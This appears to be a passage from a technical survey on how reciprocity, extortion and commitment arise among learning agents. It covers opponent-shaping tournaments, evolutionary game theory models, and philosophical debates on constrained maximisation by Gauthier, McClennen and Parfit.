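| Reciprocator | Shaping a naive learner | 0 of 8 runs with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
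| Shaper | Score against a naive learner | 2.97, with a pass mark of 3.15 |

Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournament. They had to reimplement Advantage Alignment for this game because its developers had not released the experiment's code or published the payoffs. Six failed runs under these conditions don't show that the original result was wrong, and Piche and colleagues got the method to work in language models, though some of their runs collapsed. But the original result is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published description, even though it concerns the simplest game in the field.

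The COALA-PG failure matters more for the question of how reciprocity arises, because training among both naive learners and other learning-aware agents turned extortioners into cooperators in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct the method without released code, so the fault may lie in their version. Weis and colleagues, using different algorithms, found a similar benefit from mixed opponents, but Meulemans belongs to that team too, so an independent replication would be valuable. COALA-PG's last place in the tournament is weak evidence about the original method, because the entrant had trained only against naive learners.

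### Reciprocity under further training

Naive learning tends to erode reciprocity. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Adrian Hutter tested whether cooperation survives this. Pairs of agents started with a reciprocating policy and continued learning in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where each could predict the other's choice and respond to it. Each agent received 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 40 and the other received 0.

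Four probabilities describe a policy in this game: how often the agent bases its choice on a prediction, how often it cooperates when it doesn't use one, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. Ann's prediction of Ben involves his prediction of her, and so on, so each agent must ignore its predictions with a probability of at least one in a thousand to end the chain.

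The first three probabilities started at about 95% and the last at about 5%. Two naive learners cooperated at first, but after a few hundred updates their cooperation began to break down. If Ann and Ben mirror each other, one stray defection anywhere in the chain of predictions can spread to their actual choices. Ann can stop this by cooperating whatever she predicts, so her gradient updates push her towards doing so. As she relies on predictions less often, Ben's cooperation affects her choice less, and he has less reason to cooperate. The same process weakens his own responses, so both learners gradually stop rewarding cooperation. Naive learners that started from random policies in this game ended in mutual defection.

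Two LOLA agents with the same starting policies kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates. Leniency still brought an immediate gain, but LOLA's shaping term also included leniency's effect on the opponent's next update. If Ann becomes more lenient, Ben's gradient turns towards defection, and she loses more from that than she gains from leniency. The agents still based nearly all their choices on predictions, but forgave enough predicted defections to keep retaliation from spreading.

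Cooijmans and colleagues state that naive learners can reach tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma if they start close enough to it. This need not contradict Hutter's result, since the games differ and "close enough" may mean closer than 95%. Further training also doesn't always reduce cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' work, extortioners became more cooperative as they trained against each other.

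Even the LOLA agents did not settle completely. In runs that started from random policies, payoffs were near 30 but kept fluctuating as each agent tested whether it could exploit the other. The two also ended up with different policies. One often defected when it acted without a prediction, and the other tolerated this. The tolerant agent lost very little, since final payoffs averaged 29.2 and 28.7.

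### Choosing an algorithm to play for you

Hutter treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the agents' owners. In the Tandem game, where LOLA agents push their numbers too high, two agents using Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) earn more than two LOLA agents. But a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent, and each owner does better with LOLA whatever the other picks. The choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement both owners would choose LOLA.

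The ultimatum game over $10 suggests a drawback of the safeguard that makes Stable Opponent Shaping stable. Refusing the unfair offer of $2 lowers the responder's immediate payoff, but a responder that often refuses teaches the proposer to offer more. LOLA's gradient points towards refusing under some conditions. In this game, the safeguard prevents the shaping term from reversing the direction of the update, so Stable Opponent Shaping's gradient never points towards refusing and the responder cannot learn to hold out for the even split.

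In the prisoner's dilemma with predictions, choosing an algorithm is much easier. The most important setting is η, the step size that an agent assumes its opponent uses. Agents did close to the best possible against every alternative when η was about three times the opponent's real step size. Two such LOLA agents earned 29.8 each, while two that set η ten times higher earned 23.9. An owner gains nothing by trying to look further ahead than the other owner, so there is no arms race.

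In Chicken, by contrast, each player wants the other to swerve. Hutter used payoffs of 30 each if both swerve, −30 each if they crash, and, if only one swerves, 40 for the player who goes straight and 0 for the other. Two naive learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, and small differences in their starting policies decided which. A learning-aware LOLA agent with η = 3 averaged 33.0 against one with η = 1, which got 9.8, and 39.4 against one with η = 10, which got 1.0. Two agents with η = 3 earned about 21 each when they met, while naive learners averaged 20. Learning-awareness therefore helped one player at the other's expense but barely raised their combined payoff.

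The worst outcome was in Hutter's runs with the Taylor approximations from the original papers and a high η, where pairs of LOLA agents and pairs using Stable Opponent Shaping both tended to crash. Each agent's update assumed that its opponent would swerve in response to the threat. Once both agents are going straight, an ordinary gradient would point towards swerving, but the update of an agent that overestimates its opponent's next step does not. Stable Opponent Shaping does not correct this mistake, because it keeps its update in line with a forecast that already assumes the opponent will swerve. Willi and colleagues also found that the approximation led to crashes, so the problem is not specific to games with predictions.

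### The price of refusing to yield

DUOS had the same problem when Lee and colleagues entered its prisoner's dilemma rule in a Chicken tournament without retraining it. Each player got 3 if both swerved and 0 if they crashed. If only one went straight, that player got 4 and the other got 1. M-FOS and Shaper went straight and DUOS did not swerve, so it averaged 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against Shaper. Swerving every time would have earned it at least 1. The naive learner did swerve, which earned it an average of 0.98 against each of them and put it second overall. M-FOS finished last because its threats made the naive learner swerve but led to crashes with most of the other agents.

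Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself and compared the two in a tournament without Shaper:

| | Trained on the prisoner's dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Rank among six | 1 | 3 |
| Earnings against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS's tournament score | 1.60 | 2.31 |
| Exploitability | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The version trained on Chicken had learned to yield. It earned more than the stubborn version but ranked lower, because its opponents gained even more from its yielding. The stubborn version scores nearly perfectly on exploitability, but it earns less because it crashes.

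Retaliating loses a player much less in the prisoner's dilemma than in Chicken. Against an opponent who keeps defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so continuing to retaliate loses nothing unless the opponent would have returned to cooperation. This is why BRS agents can get full cooperation from a best responder and still limit their losses to a permanent defector. In Chicken, a player who stands firm against an opponent who never swerves earns 1 less per round than by swerving, and recovers the loss only if the opponent eventually learns to swerve.

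Retaliation also protects a fixed policy better than it protects an agent that is still learning. A fixed tit-for-tat player never falls more than one defection behind its opponent. LOLA usually learns something close to tit-for-tat when it trains with other LOLA agents, yet M-FOS pushed it below the payoff for mutual defection by influencing what it learned. An agent that stops learning is safe from this kind of attack, but it can no longer adapt to an opponent that will not give way. Because M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, which swerve in Chicken, they kept driving straight at opponents that did not swerve. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes a related danger, that agents trained separately by different developers may insist on incompatible ideas of an acceptable bargain.

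## Evolutionary models: selection on strategies and on learning rules

A tournament scores agents against one fixed set of opponents. If the agents' owners then copied the winners and dropped the losers, the opponents would change too, and an agent that had done well might start doing badly. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. In its simplest models, each member of a population has a fixed strategy and plays against randomly chosen others, and members that earn more leave more copies of themselves. Occasionally a copy comes out different, as a *mutant*. In a very large population, the share xᵢ of strategy i changes according to the replicator equation,

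dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i and f̄ is the average over the whole population. The copying can stand for biological reproduction or for imitation.

Individuals in these models do not learn, so retaliation never changes a defector's behavior. Retaliation can still spread, because it keeps defectors' payoffs low, which keeps defectors rare.

### Why no strategy is safe

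A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if any small group of mutants does worse than the residents who play it. The mutants must either earn less than residents do against residents, or earn the same against residents and less against mutants. Axelrod had argued that reciprocity, once established, is evolutionarily stable. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that no strategy without randomisation is stable in this sense.

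Tit-for-tat fails the test because of unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs from the first section and γ = 0.9, everyone in a mixture of the two strategies earns 10 per game. Selection therefore favors neither strategy, and the share x of unconditional cooperators changes by chance, which is called *drift*. A defector entering this population earns 2 against tit-for-tat and 20 against an unconditional cooperator, or 2 + 18x on average. This is more than 10 when x is above 4/9.

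For other discount factors γ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2γ). This is the condition that Wolfe and Plotkin derived for gradient learners, applied to a population. The average degree of reciprocity in the mixture is 1 − x, and defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation when this average falls below 1/(2γ).

Defectors hurt unconditional cooperators most. Once those cooperators are gone, tit-for-tat earns more than defection if it still makes up more than a ninth of the population, and the defectors don't take over. Below that share, everyone ends up defecting.

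García and van Veelen call this two-step process an *indirect invasion*, in which one mutant spreads without any advantage and gives a second mutant an advantage it would otherwise lack. Their *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that such a path leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including mutual defection, if the game is likely enough to continue after each round. In a population of permanent defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent behaves just like the residents, so it can drift in. Once it makes up about a fifth of the population (at γ = 0.9), a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies earns more than the residents, because it and the first mutant both cooperate from the second round on.

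The theorem shows only that these paths exist, so *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses simulations to test whether populations take them. The strategies were finite automata, simple programs that change internal state according to the opponent's moves, with no limit on the number of states. Populations kept cycling between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

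García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, because the theorem applies to strategies of any sophistication. The share of time a population spends cooperating depends on which mutants appear and how often.

A small penalty for complexity favours defection. According to *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), permanent defection then resists every invader whose share of the population is below a certain threshold, while the more cooperative equilibria remain open to indirect invasion. In the two examples, an unconditional cooperator is simpler than a tit-for-tat player, so it now has an advantage instead of a tie. The strategy that opened the way out of defection is more complex than plain defection, so it can no longer enter by neutral drift.

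### What mistakes change

When players occasionally make mistakes, unconditional cooperators don't need luck to spread among tit-for-tat players. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, calculate that in an endless game with rare errors, an unconditional cooperator averages 1 per round against tit-for-tat, on the scale used here, while two tit-for-tat players average 0.5. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Hutter's naive learners drifted towards leniency for the same reason.

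Mistakes can also make a strategy stable. Without them, a mutant that differs from the residents only in situations that never arise earns the same payoff as they do, so selection does not act against it. If mistakes make every situation arise sometimes, such differences affect payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) proves that a strategy without randomisation can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Permanent defection and a modified tit-for-tat both meet this condition.

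Under ordinary tit-for-tat, Ben would do better to forgive Ann's mistake than to retaliate as the strategy requires. Contrite tit-for-tat removes this problem by having the player who made the mistake accept one retaliation without answering it. Ben then gets 2 for retaliating and 9 from the cooperation that follows, a total of 11, against 10 if he forgives. Ann gets −1 and then 9, a total of 8. If she defected again to avoid the −1, she would only postpone her punishment, and her total would be 7.2. Both are choosing act-level best responses. Mistakes therefore stabilise reciprocity only in a form that requires no commitment.

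This kind of contrition depends on both players agreeing about who made the mistake, which they may not do if each sees the other's moves privately and sometimes misreads them. *Instability of Belief-Free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) studies belief-free equilibria, which economists most often use to explain cooperation under these conditions. In such an equilibrium, a player's strategy is a best response whatever the opponent has seen, so neither has to guess what the other believes. This requires the players to be often indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A mutant that defects whenever it is indifferent can therefore take over, and permanent defectors can then take over from the mutant. Permanent defection is evolutionarily stable in this setting. Cooperation can survive if the two players' observations are closely correlated, or if they can tell each other what they saw.

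### Extortioners in a population

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent, so one might expect extortion to spread. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, show why it doesn't. They start with one of Press and Dyson's strategies that fix the opponent's score, in this case at 2 per round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player averages:

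| | Against the score-fixer | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Score-fixer | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The score-fixer beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But both strategies earn 2 against a score-fixer, and Pavlov earns more against Pavlov than the score-fixer does, so Pavlov has the higher average payoff in any mixture of the two. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov always drove the score-fixer to extinction, even when the score-fixer started as 90% of the population.

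Extortion has the same weakness, but more severely, because two extortioners earn only 1 each. In a population of unconditional cooperators, the first extortioners with a factor of 3 earn 3.73 per round, while the cooperators earn 3 with each other. As the extortioners spread, they meet each other more often, and their share stops growing at 4/9 of the population. They can spread even less among players who defend themselves against extortion and cooperate with each other.

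Extortioners can nevertheless help cooperation start. García and van Veelen credit this finding to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, who also found that extortion is never a stable outcome. Extortioners and permanent defectors all earn 1 against each other, so extortioners can drift into a population of defectors. A cooperator earns nothing against a defector but 1.91 against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3. Once extortioners make up just over half of the population, cooperators earn more than the residents.

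Very small populations are an exception. In a population of two, each player's only opponent is also its only competitor, so selection favours whichever wins the match.

An extortioner that recognised its own kind could avoid the low payoffs that extortioners get against each other. Adami and Hintze gave the score-fixer a tag that let it cooperate with others like it. It could then displace players that always defect if it started as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be temporary, because opponents can evolve to copy the tag. The neural networks that Meulemans and colleagues trained extorted naive learners but cooperated with each other. They recognised each other by behaviour instead of a tag. Behaviour is probably harder to imitate, though nobody trained an impostor to test this.

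### How much forgiveness survives

Press and Dyson's method also produces strategies that accept the smaller share. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call them *generous*. With the payoffs from the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 1, a generous Ben enforces

1 − s_Ben = k × (1 − s_Ann), with k greater than 1,

where s_Ben and s_Ann are the long-run scores. If Ann doesn't cooperate fully, both fall short of 1, and Ben falls short by k times as much. Generous tit-for-tat is an example. If it forgives a fifth of defections, a permanent defector earns 0.4 against it and it earns −0.2, so the shortfalls are 0.6 and 1.2, and k is 2.

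Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy *robust* if no single mutant has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, the chance it would have without selection. When payoffs only weakly affect reproduction, a strategy of this generous type is robust if k is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1.97 for a population of 100 and approaches 2 as the population grows.

For large populations, one can derive the limit from their criterion for robustness, with each term a long-run score:

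(mutant against mutant) + 2 × (mutant against resident) ≤ (resident against mutant) + 2 × (resident against resident).

The most dangerous mutant takes advantage of the residents but cooperates fully with its own kind. If it reduces a resident's payoff by L per round, its own payoff falls by L/k. The condition becomes 1 + 2(1 − L/k) ≤ (1 − L) + 2, which simplifies to k ≤ 2.

A generous tit-for-tat player can therefore forgive at most a fifth of defections for its strategy to last in a large population. In a single pair, it could forgive up to half before its opponent gained by defecting. Selection is stricter because a mutant can gain from playing its own copies as well as the residents.

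The simulations support this analysis. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 populations of 100 players with extortion strategies, and on average the populations evolved generous ones. When mutants could have any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance, and much less time than expected near extortion strategies. Pavlov also did well, although some mutants have an advantage against it.

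A strategy that is "robust" by Stewart and Plotkin's test can still be replaced, because the test covers only one mutant at a time and an indirect invasion needs two. An unconditional cooperator ties with a generous player, so it can spread by drift and make it easier for defectors to invade.

### Opponents that do not bend

Extortion does badly in these populations because extortioners leave fewer copies. An individual extortioner might also learn to make fairer demands when it plays against a fixed player using one of Chen and Fu's *unbending* strategies. The higher the extortioner sets its extortion factor against such a player, the less it earns, so it does best with a factor of 1.

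Generous tit-for-tat has this property. The table compares a version that forgives a fifth of defections with unconditional cooperation, using the payoffs from the first section. Each cell gives the extortioner's score and then its opponent's:

| Extortion factor | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.20, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.33 |
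| 3 | 1.29, 0.43 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.43, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.05 |

The extortioner still outscores its opponent in every match where its extortion factor is above 1. But generous tit-for-tat lowers both players' payoffs when cooperation is incomplete, so the extortioner earns less from a larger share of the gains than it would from an equal share under full cooperation.

*Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies general classes of unbending strategies, including many well-known ones. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) adds PSO Gambler, an unbending strategy designed by an optimisation algorithm, to a simulated population of unconditional cooperators and extortioners who interact with their neighbours. PSO Gambler's long-run share stayed almost constant as the extortion factor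 rose, and its presence limited the harm that extortioners did to cooperation.

The unbending player also holds to a commitment. It earns only 0.20 against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 3, but would earn 0.43 by cooperating unconditionally. Refusing to cooperate unconditionally benefits the player only if the extortioner can adapt.

### Preferences as commitments

Selection can also act on what individuals want, or on how they learn, instead of on their strategies. Economists call one version of this the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Each individual acts on its preferences, which may include fairness or revenge, but only material payoff, such as money or offspring, determines which preferences spread. An individual that doesn't try to maximise its material payoff may get more of it than one that does.

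In the one-round game that introduced commitment in the theory section, for example, Ben normally plays Top, Ann answers with Left, and he gets 2. Suppose a mutant Ben simply likes playing Bottom. If Ann can see this, she plays Right and he gets 3, so the preference spreads. If she can't, she still expects Top and plays Left, so he gets only 1 and the preference dies out.

The result therefore depends on whether others can observe preferences. Those preferences also have to be hard to fake, because if Ben only appeared to like Bottom, he could play Top against Right and get 4.

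If Ann and Ben interact for long enough, his preferences can influence what she learns even if she can't see them, because she can adapt to what he does.

### Selfish learning against a fairness rule

In their 2022 study of selfish learning, McAvoy and colleagues tested whether this is enough for a less selfish rule to win. Their selfish learner, described in the first section, keeps a small random change to its strategy if its own payoff rises. The competing rule tries the same kind of change but judges it differently. With probability

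ω = exp(−(payoff difference)²/(2σ²)),

it keeps the change if the sum of both payoffs rises. Otherwise it keeps the change if the difference between them shrinks. McAvoy and colleagues call this "fairness-mediated team learning". In their main game, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the opponent 2, they set σ to 0.1. A payoff difference of 0.1 then gives a 61% chance of judging by the sum, but a difference of 0.3 gives only 1%.

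Only about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one learner used the fairness rule, even if both started out always defecting. Two permanent defectors have equal payoffs, so the rule favours changes that raise the pair's total payoff, and the learner begins to cooperate occasionally. This puts the opponent ahead, and the rule then favours changes that close the gap, such as cooperating less after a defection. Eventually, the learner reciprocates cooperation and punishes defection enough that its selfish opponent gains by cooperating too.

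Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner that considered only the total ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish opponent defected, and one that considered only fairness got equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness did about as well as selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete. They measured what each rule earned against itself and the other after a given number of learning steps, and used the replicator equation to see which would spread:

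| Learning steps before payoffs count | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | The outcome depends on how common each rule is at the start |
| More than about 60 | The fairness rule takes over |

At first, the fairness rule is open to exploitation by an opponent that has not yet learned to cooperate. Later both benefit. The selfish learner still earns at least as much as the fairness learner in every pairing, but as with Pavlov and the score-fixer, selection can favour the strategy that earns less in direct matches. When the fairness rule is rare, nearly everyone plays against selfish learners, so it spreads if it earns more against them than they earn against each other. With enough learning steps, it could take over even from a starting share of one in a thousand.

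The 60-step threshold probably makes the fairness rule look better than it is. Selection counts payoffs only at the end of the chosen number of steps, so it ignores the losses from early exploitation. If selection added up payoffs over the whole course of learning, as the meta-games do, the fairness rule would need longer to overtake selfish learning.

The fairness rule also wins in the stag hunt, and in the snowdrift game when mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. (Snowdrift has the same payoff order as Chicken, with swerving as cooperation.) Selfish learning can survive in snowdrift games where taking turns would give a higher total than mutual cooperation, and in the hero game, where both players gain if one departs from mutual cooperation, though the one who departs gains less. Selfish pairs in these games usually settle into different roles, which gives them the highest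 total payoff but splits it unequally. A fairer split of the same total brings no advantage because selection acts on a rule's average payoff.

People also seemed to follow something closer to the fairness rule in the human experiment mentioned in the first section. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data, in which a computer played either a strongly extortionate or a strongly generous strategy. In both cases, each extra cent a participant gave the computer earned the participant a third of a cent. Cooperation started at 31% in both groups and rose to 85% against the generous program, but only to 33% against the extortionate one. Simulated fairness learners also stopped short of full cooperation with the extortioner, whereas selfish learners cooperated fully. Each group had only 16 participants, and according to McAvoy and colleagues, the difference disappears when people know they are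 playing a computer.

These results show that selfish learning is unstable, but not that the fairness rule would survive against every competitor. They cover only two rules, neither designed to exploit a learner. Against a fixed extortioner, a learner using the fairness rule would do worse than a selfish one because it would keep rejecting terms that never improve. It also needs to know how a change would affect its opponent's payoff, information that many opponent-shaping methods also require.

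### When noisier learning pays

A learning rule can differ in how reliably it pursues a goal as well as in the goal itself. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, gave every learner the same selfish goal and let selection act on its *payoff sensitivity* β. Two players play a one-round game again and again. At each step, one of them compares its current action with the alternative and switches with probability

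1/(1 + exp(−β × gain from switching)).

A player with β = 0 switches with probability 1/2, while one with a very high β switches only if doing so raises its payoff.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity, β, rose without limit. The more sensitive player defects more often and earns more than its opponent, but as the whole population becomes more sensitive, everyone's payoff falls. The exceptions were games in which a player gains very little by defecting against a cooperator. In those games, a player who sometimes cooperates makes the other more likely to cooperate too.

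This is consistent with the success of the fairness rule. In Couto and colleagues' main model, players choose between single moves and treat the other player's move as given, so they can't learn to reciprocate. No-regret learners that choose one move at a time end up defecting for the same reason.

In many snowdrift games, β stopped rising at a finite value. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player does best as the only defector, getting 1.5 while the other gets 0.1. When Couto and colleagues paired a noisy learner (β = 2) with a sensitive one (β = 16) in this game, the noisy learner earned more.

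Suppose the noisy learner is the one cooperating. It would lose 0.1 by defecting, but it still switches with probability 0.45 when it gets the chance. Both learners are then defecting, and the sensitive learner can gain 0.1 by cooperating, which it does with probability 0.83. If it does, the noisy learner ends up in the better role. The noisy learner leaves that role with probability only 0.27, because it would lose 0.5 by leaving. When the sensitive learner is the one cooperating, it rarely starts the reverse exchange, switching to defection with probability only 0.17.

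Noise works here as a weak form of commitment, because a player who doesn't respond reliably to small losses leaves its opponent to adjust. But two noisy players often end up in the same role, so each player does best with a different sensitivity from its opponent's. In the simulated population, β settled at about 5.6. The stubborn agents in the earlier Chicken tournaments had no comparable limit and crashed into each other.

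In some stag hunts the population split in two, with one group acting almost at random and the other choosing best responses. Couto and colleagues also found finite sensitivities with four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning, mostly in games with more than one equilibrium. In their supplementary analysis of a repeated game where players choose only between tit-for-tat and permanent defection, all three patterns appeared, depending on how much players valued the future.

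### From populations to gradient-trained networks

The strategies and learning rules in these models change by random mutation and copying, whereas a neural network changes by gradient steps. The models' payoff comparisons still apply to neural networks, because what two strategies earn against each other doesn't depend on how they arose. If companies copied the agents that earned the most, the models' predictions about which strategies spread could apply to those agents too, however each company had trained them.

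Something similar to drift can occur within a single network, through a different mechanism. LOQA agents became less likely to retaliate as they trained on cooperative games, perhaps because the parameters that determine a network's response to defection also affect its behaviour in other situations. The evolutionary models can't predict how quickly this happens, since their rate of drift depends on mutation and population size. Adding defections to the training games should preserve retaliation only if retaliating then raises the agent's return. Otherwise the gradient may favour leniency, as selection does when tit-for-tat players make mistakes.

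Whether reciprocity arises depends on which changes to a strategy are easy to make. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that reciprocity never evolved spontaneously in populations of simulated robots. When the experimenters added about one reciprocating robot per generation, selection maintained reciprocity in all 15 runs, which led to a good deal of helping. The obstacle was that mutation did not produce reciprocity. A memory-one model leaves out this obstacle, because a mutant can get any set of probabilities in one step. Zhao and colleagues found a similar obstacle in gradient learning, where LOLA failed to find tit-for-tat after they rearranged a policy's parameters.

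Extortion succeeds in very small populations, but this does not carry over to pairs of networks that train together, because gradient training adjusts each network to increase its own return, not its lead over its opponent.

The work on learning rules has a closer parallel in machine learning, because an outer optimiser such as the one that produced DUOS also selects a rule by the payoff it earns. The thresholds of 20 and 60 steps apply to a random search over five probabilities, and we have no way to convert them into gradient updates. But trial length should also affect which rule does best in other settings, because agents have to learn to cooperate before cooperation raises their payoffs. A developer who compares learning rules in short trials may therefore choose naive learning even if another rule would earn a higher payoff over the whole time the agents are in use.

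## What these policies maximise

Training may have produced an agent because it earned the highest expected return, even though the agent retaliates at a loss. An agent maximises expected utility when it chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, which for a reinforcement learner are its discounted rewards. The dispute is over whether the trained agent maximises expected utility when it retaliates, or whether only the training process did.

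### The opponent's learning as part of the problem

Shaping a single learner is formally a problem for one agent. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose Ann's learning rule is fixed. Apart from chance, what she does in any game then depends only on her starting policy and on what has happened so far.
2. She is therefore part of Ben's environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that specifying the other agents' policies turns a game into an environment for one agent, and that this environment can include the others' learning.
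3. Such an environment has an optimal policy in the ordinary sense. Its states include Ann's current parameters (or the history of play, if Ben can't see them), and in every state that play can reach, an optimal policy picks the act with the highest expected return.
4. The outer optimiser searches for this policy. If the solution includes retaliation, then retaliating earns the most from that point on, once we count what Ann learns from it.

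In the first section's example, Ann defects by mistake, and Ben loses 0.8 if he retaliates once instead of forgiving her. If each such retaliation also changes her next update enough to earn him an extra 0.1 in every later game, he should retaliate as long as more than eight games remain and forgive her after that. Each of these choices is an act-level best response, because how Ann will respond includes how she will learn. On this view, Ben's retaliation seemed not to maximise his payoff only because the calculation stopped at the end of one game.

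Some trained agents behave as this account predicts. COALA-PG agents defected more as their naive opponents had less left to learn, and DUOS's final policy, when played from the start, did not teach a learner to cooperate.

A memory-one agent, however, must keep one policy for the whole series. Even if that policy has the highest return from the start, it keeps retaliating in the last eight games, when forgiving would earn more. Step 4 also describes the search, not the agent it produces. A finished network keeps the responses that raised its return in training, even when it later meets opponents they don't influence.

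### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

The philosopher David Gauthier defended agents of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act with the highest expected utility, while a *constrained maximiser* keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who do the same, even when breaking one would bring more utility. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get in dealings with others, and that it is rational to act on it once one has it.

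The argument depends on how well others can recognise the disposition. Suppose Ann and Ben play a single round with the payoffs from the first section. Ann cooperates only if she takes Ben for a constrained maximiser, she judges him correctly with probability p, and he can tell what she is going to do. If he is a constrained maximiser, he gets 1 when she judges him correctly and 0 otherwise, for an average of p. If he is a straightforward maximiser, he gets 2 when she misjudges him and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − p). Ben therefore does better as a constrained maximiser when p is above 2/3. As McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, he does better because others admit him to arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximiser. He gains nothing from the choice to cooperate itself.

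McClennen also distinguishes constraint from foresight. If cooperating makes the other player cooperate, he argues, a constrained maximiser is just a straightforward maximiser "in a more effective guise". Both can be expected to play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They differ in the last round of a finite game, where only the constrained maximiser cooperates, provided it expects the other player to be one too. By this standard, an agent that retaliates to influence a learner's later updates is not constrained. A counterexample to maximisation would have to retaliate or cooperate when doing so lowered its own reward and could no longer influence anybody.

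In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier accepted this view even for nuclear deterrence. Intending to retaliate may prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation is pointless and suicidal, but Gauthier held that it is still rational, because one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

McClennen's own theory starts from planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but together serve them badly. Ben has such a problem if he forgives each of Ann's defections because forgiving looks best at the time, and Ann learns from this to defect in every round. A *sophisticated* chooser adopts only plans they expect to want to carry out when the time comes, while a *resolute* chooser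 adopts the best plan and carries it out. Critics reply that people can make resolutions but can't bind themselves to them. That objection has little force when applied to a trained network with fixed weights, because the network carries out its policy without choosing again.

In McClennen's account, the resolute agent never acts against its preferences. After adopting the plan, it prefers the act that the plan prescribes, so it still maximises its preferences among the available acts, though not its preferences among outcomes considered separately. For trained agents, this defence makes maximisation too easy. Any policy maximises some preference over acts, such as a preference for doing whatever the policy prescribes. To say that an agent maximises is informative only if something other than its behaviour determines what it should be maximising, and in these experiments the reward does.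 A resolute Ben who retaliates in the last game earns less reward than he could. (The Reciprocator, and the individuals in the indirect evolutionary approach, can be maximisers in the full sense, but what they maximise differs from the payoff by which others judge them.)

### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that it must then be rational to act on it. In one of his examples, two people who can read each other's intentions live on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If the other man acts on his disposition, both die.

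Gauthier first held that ignoring the threat would be rational, because the disposition was a good bet when the man acquired it. He later added that the man must still have reason to think acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the disposition once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised principle, the man should still refuse to hand over the coconut.

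A weaker principle, that people should act on a disposition only while having it is good for them, avoids this result but gives up much of what Gauthier wanted to defend. Being trustworthy helps when people negotiate an agreement. But once the other side has done its part, someone who could secretly break a promise would do better to lose the disposition, at least for long enough to break it.

Parfit adds that the ordinary self-interest theory already recommends acquiring useful dispositions, since acquiring them is itself an act with good consequences. The acts against the agent's interest that these dispositions later produce are side effects. A deterrent works through the intention to retaliate, and if it succeeds, no retaliation takes place.

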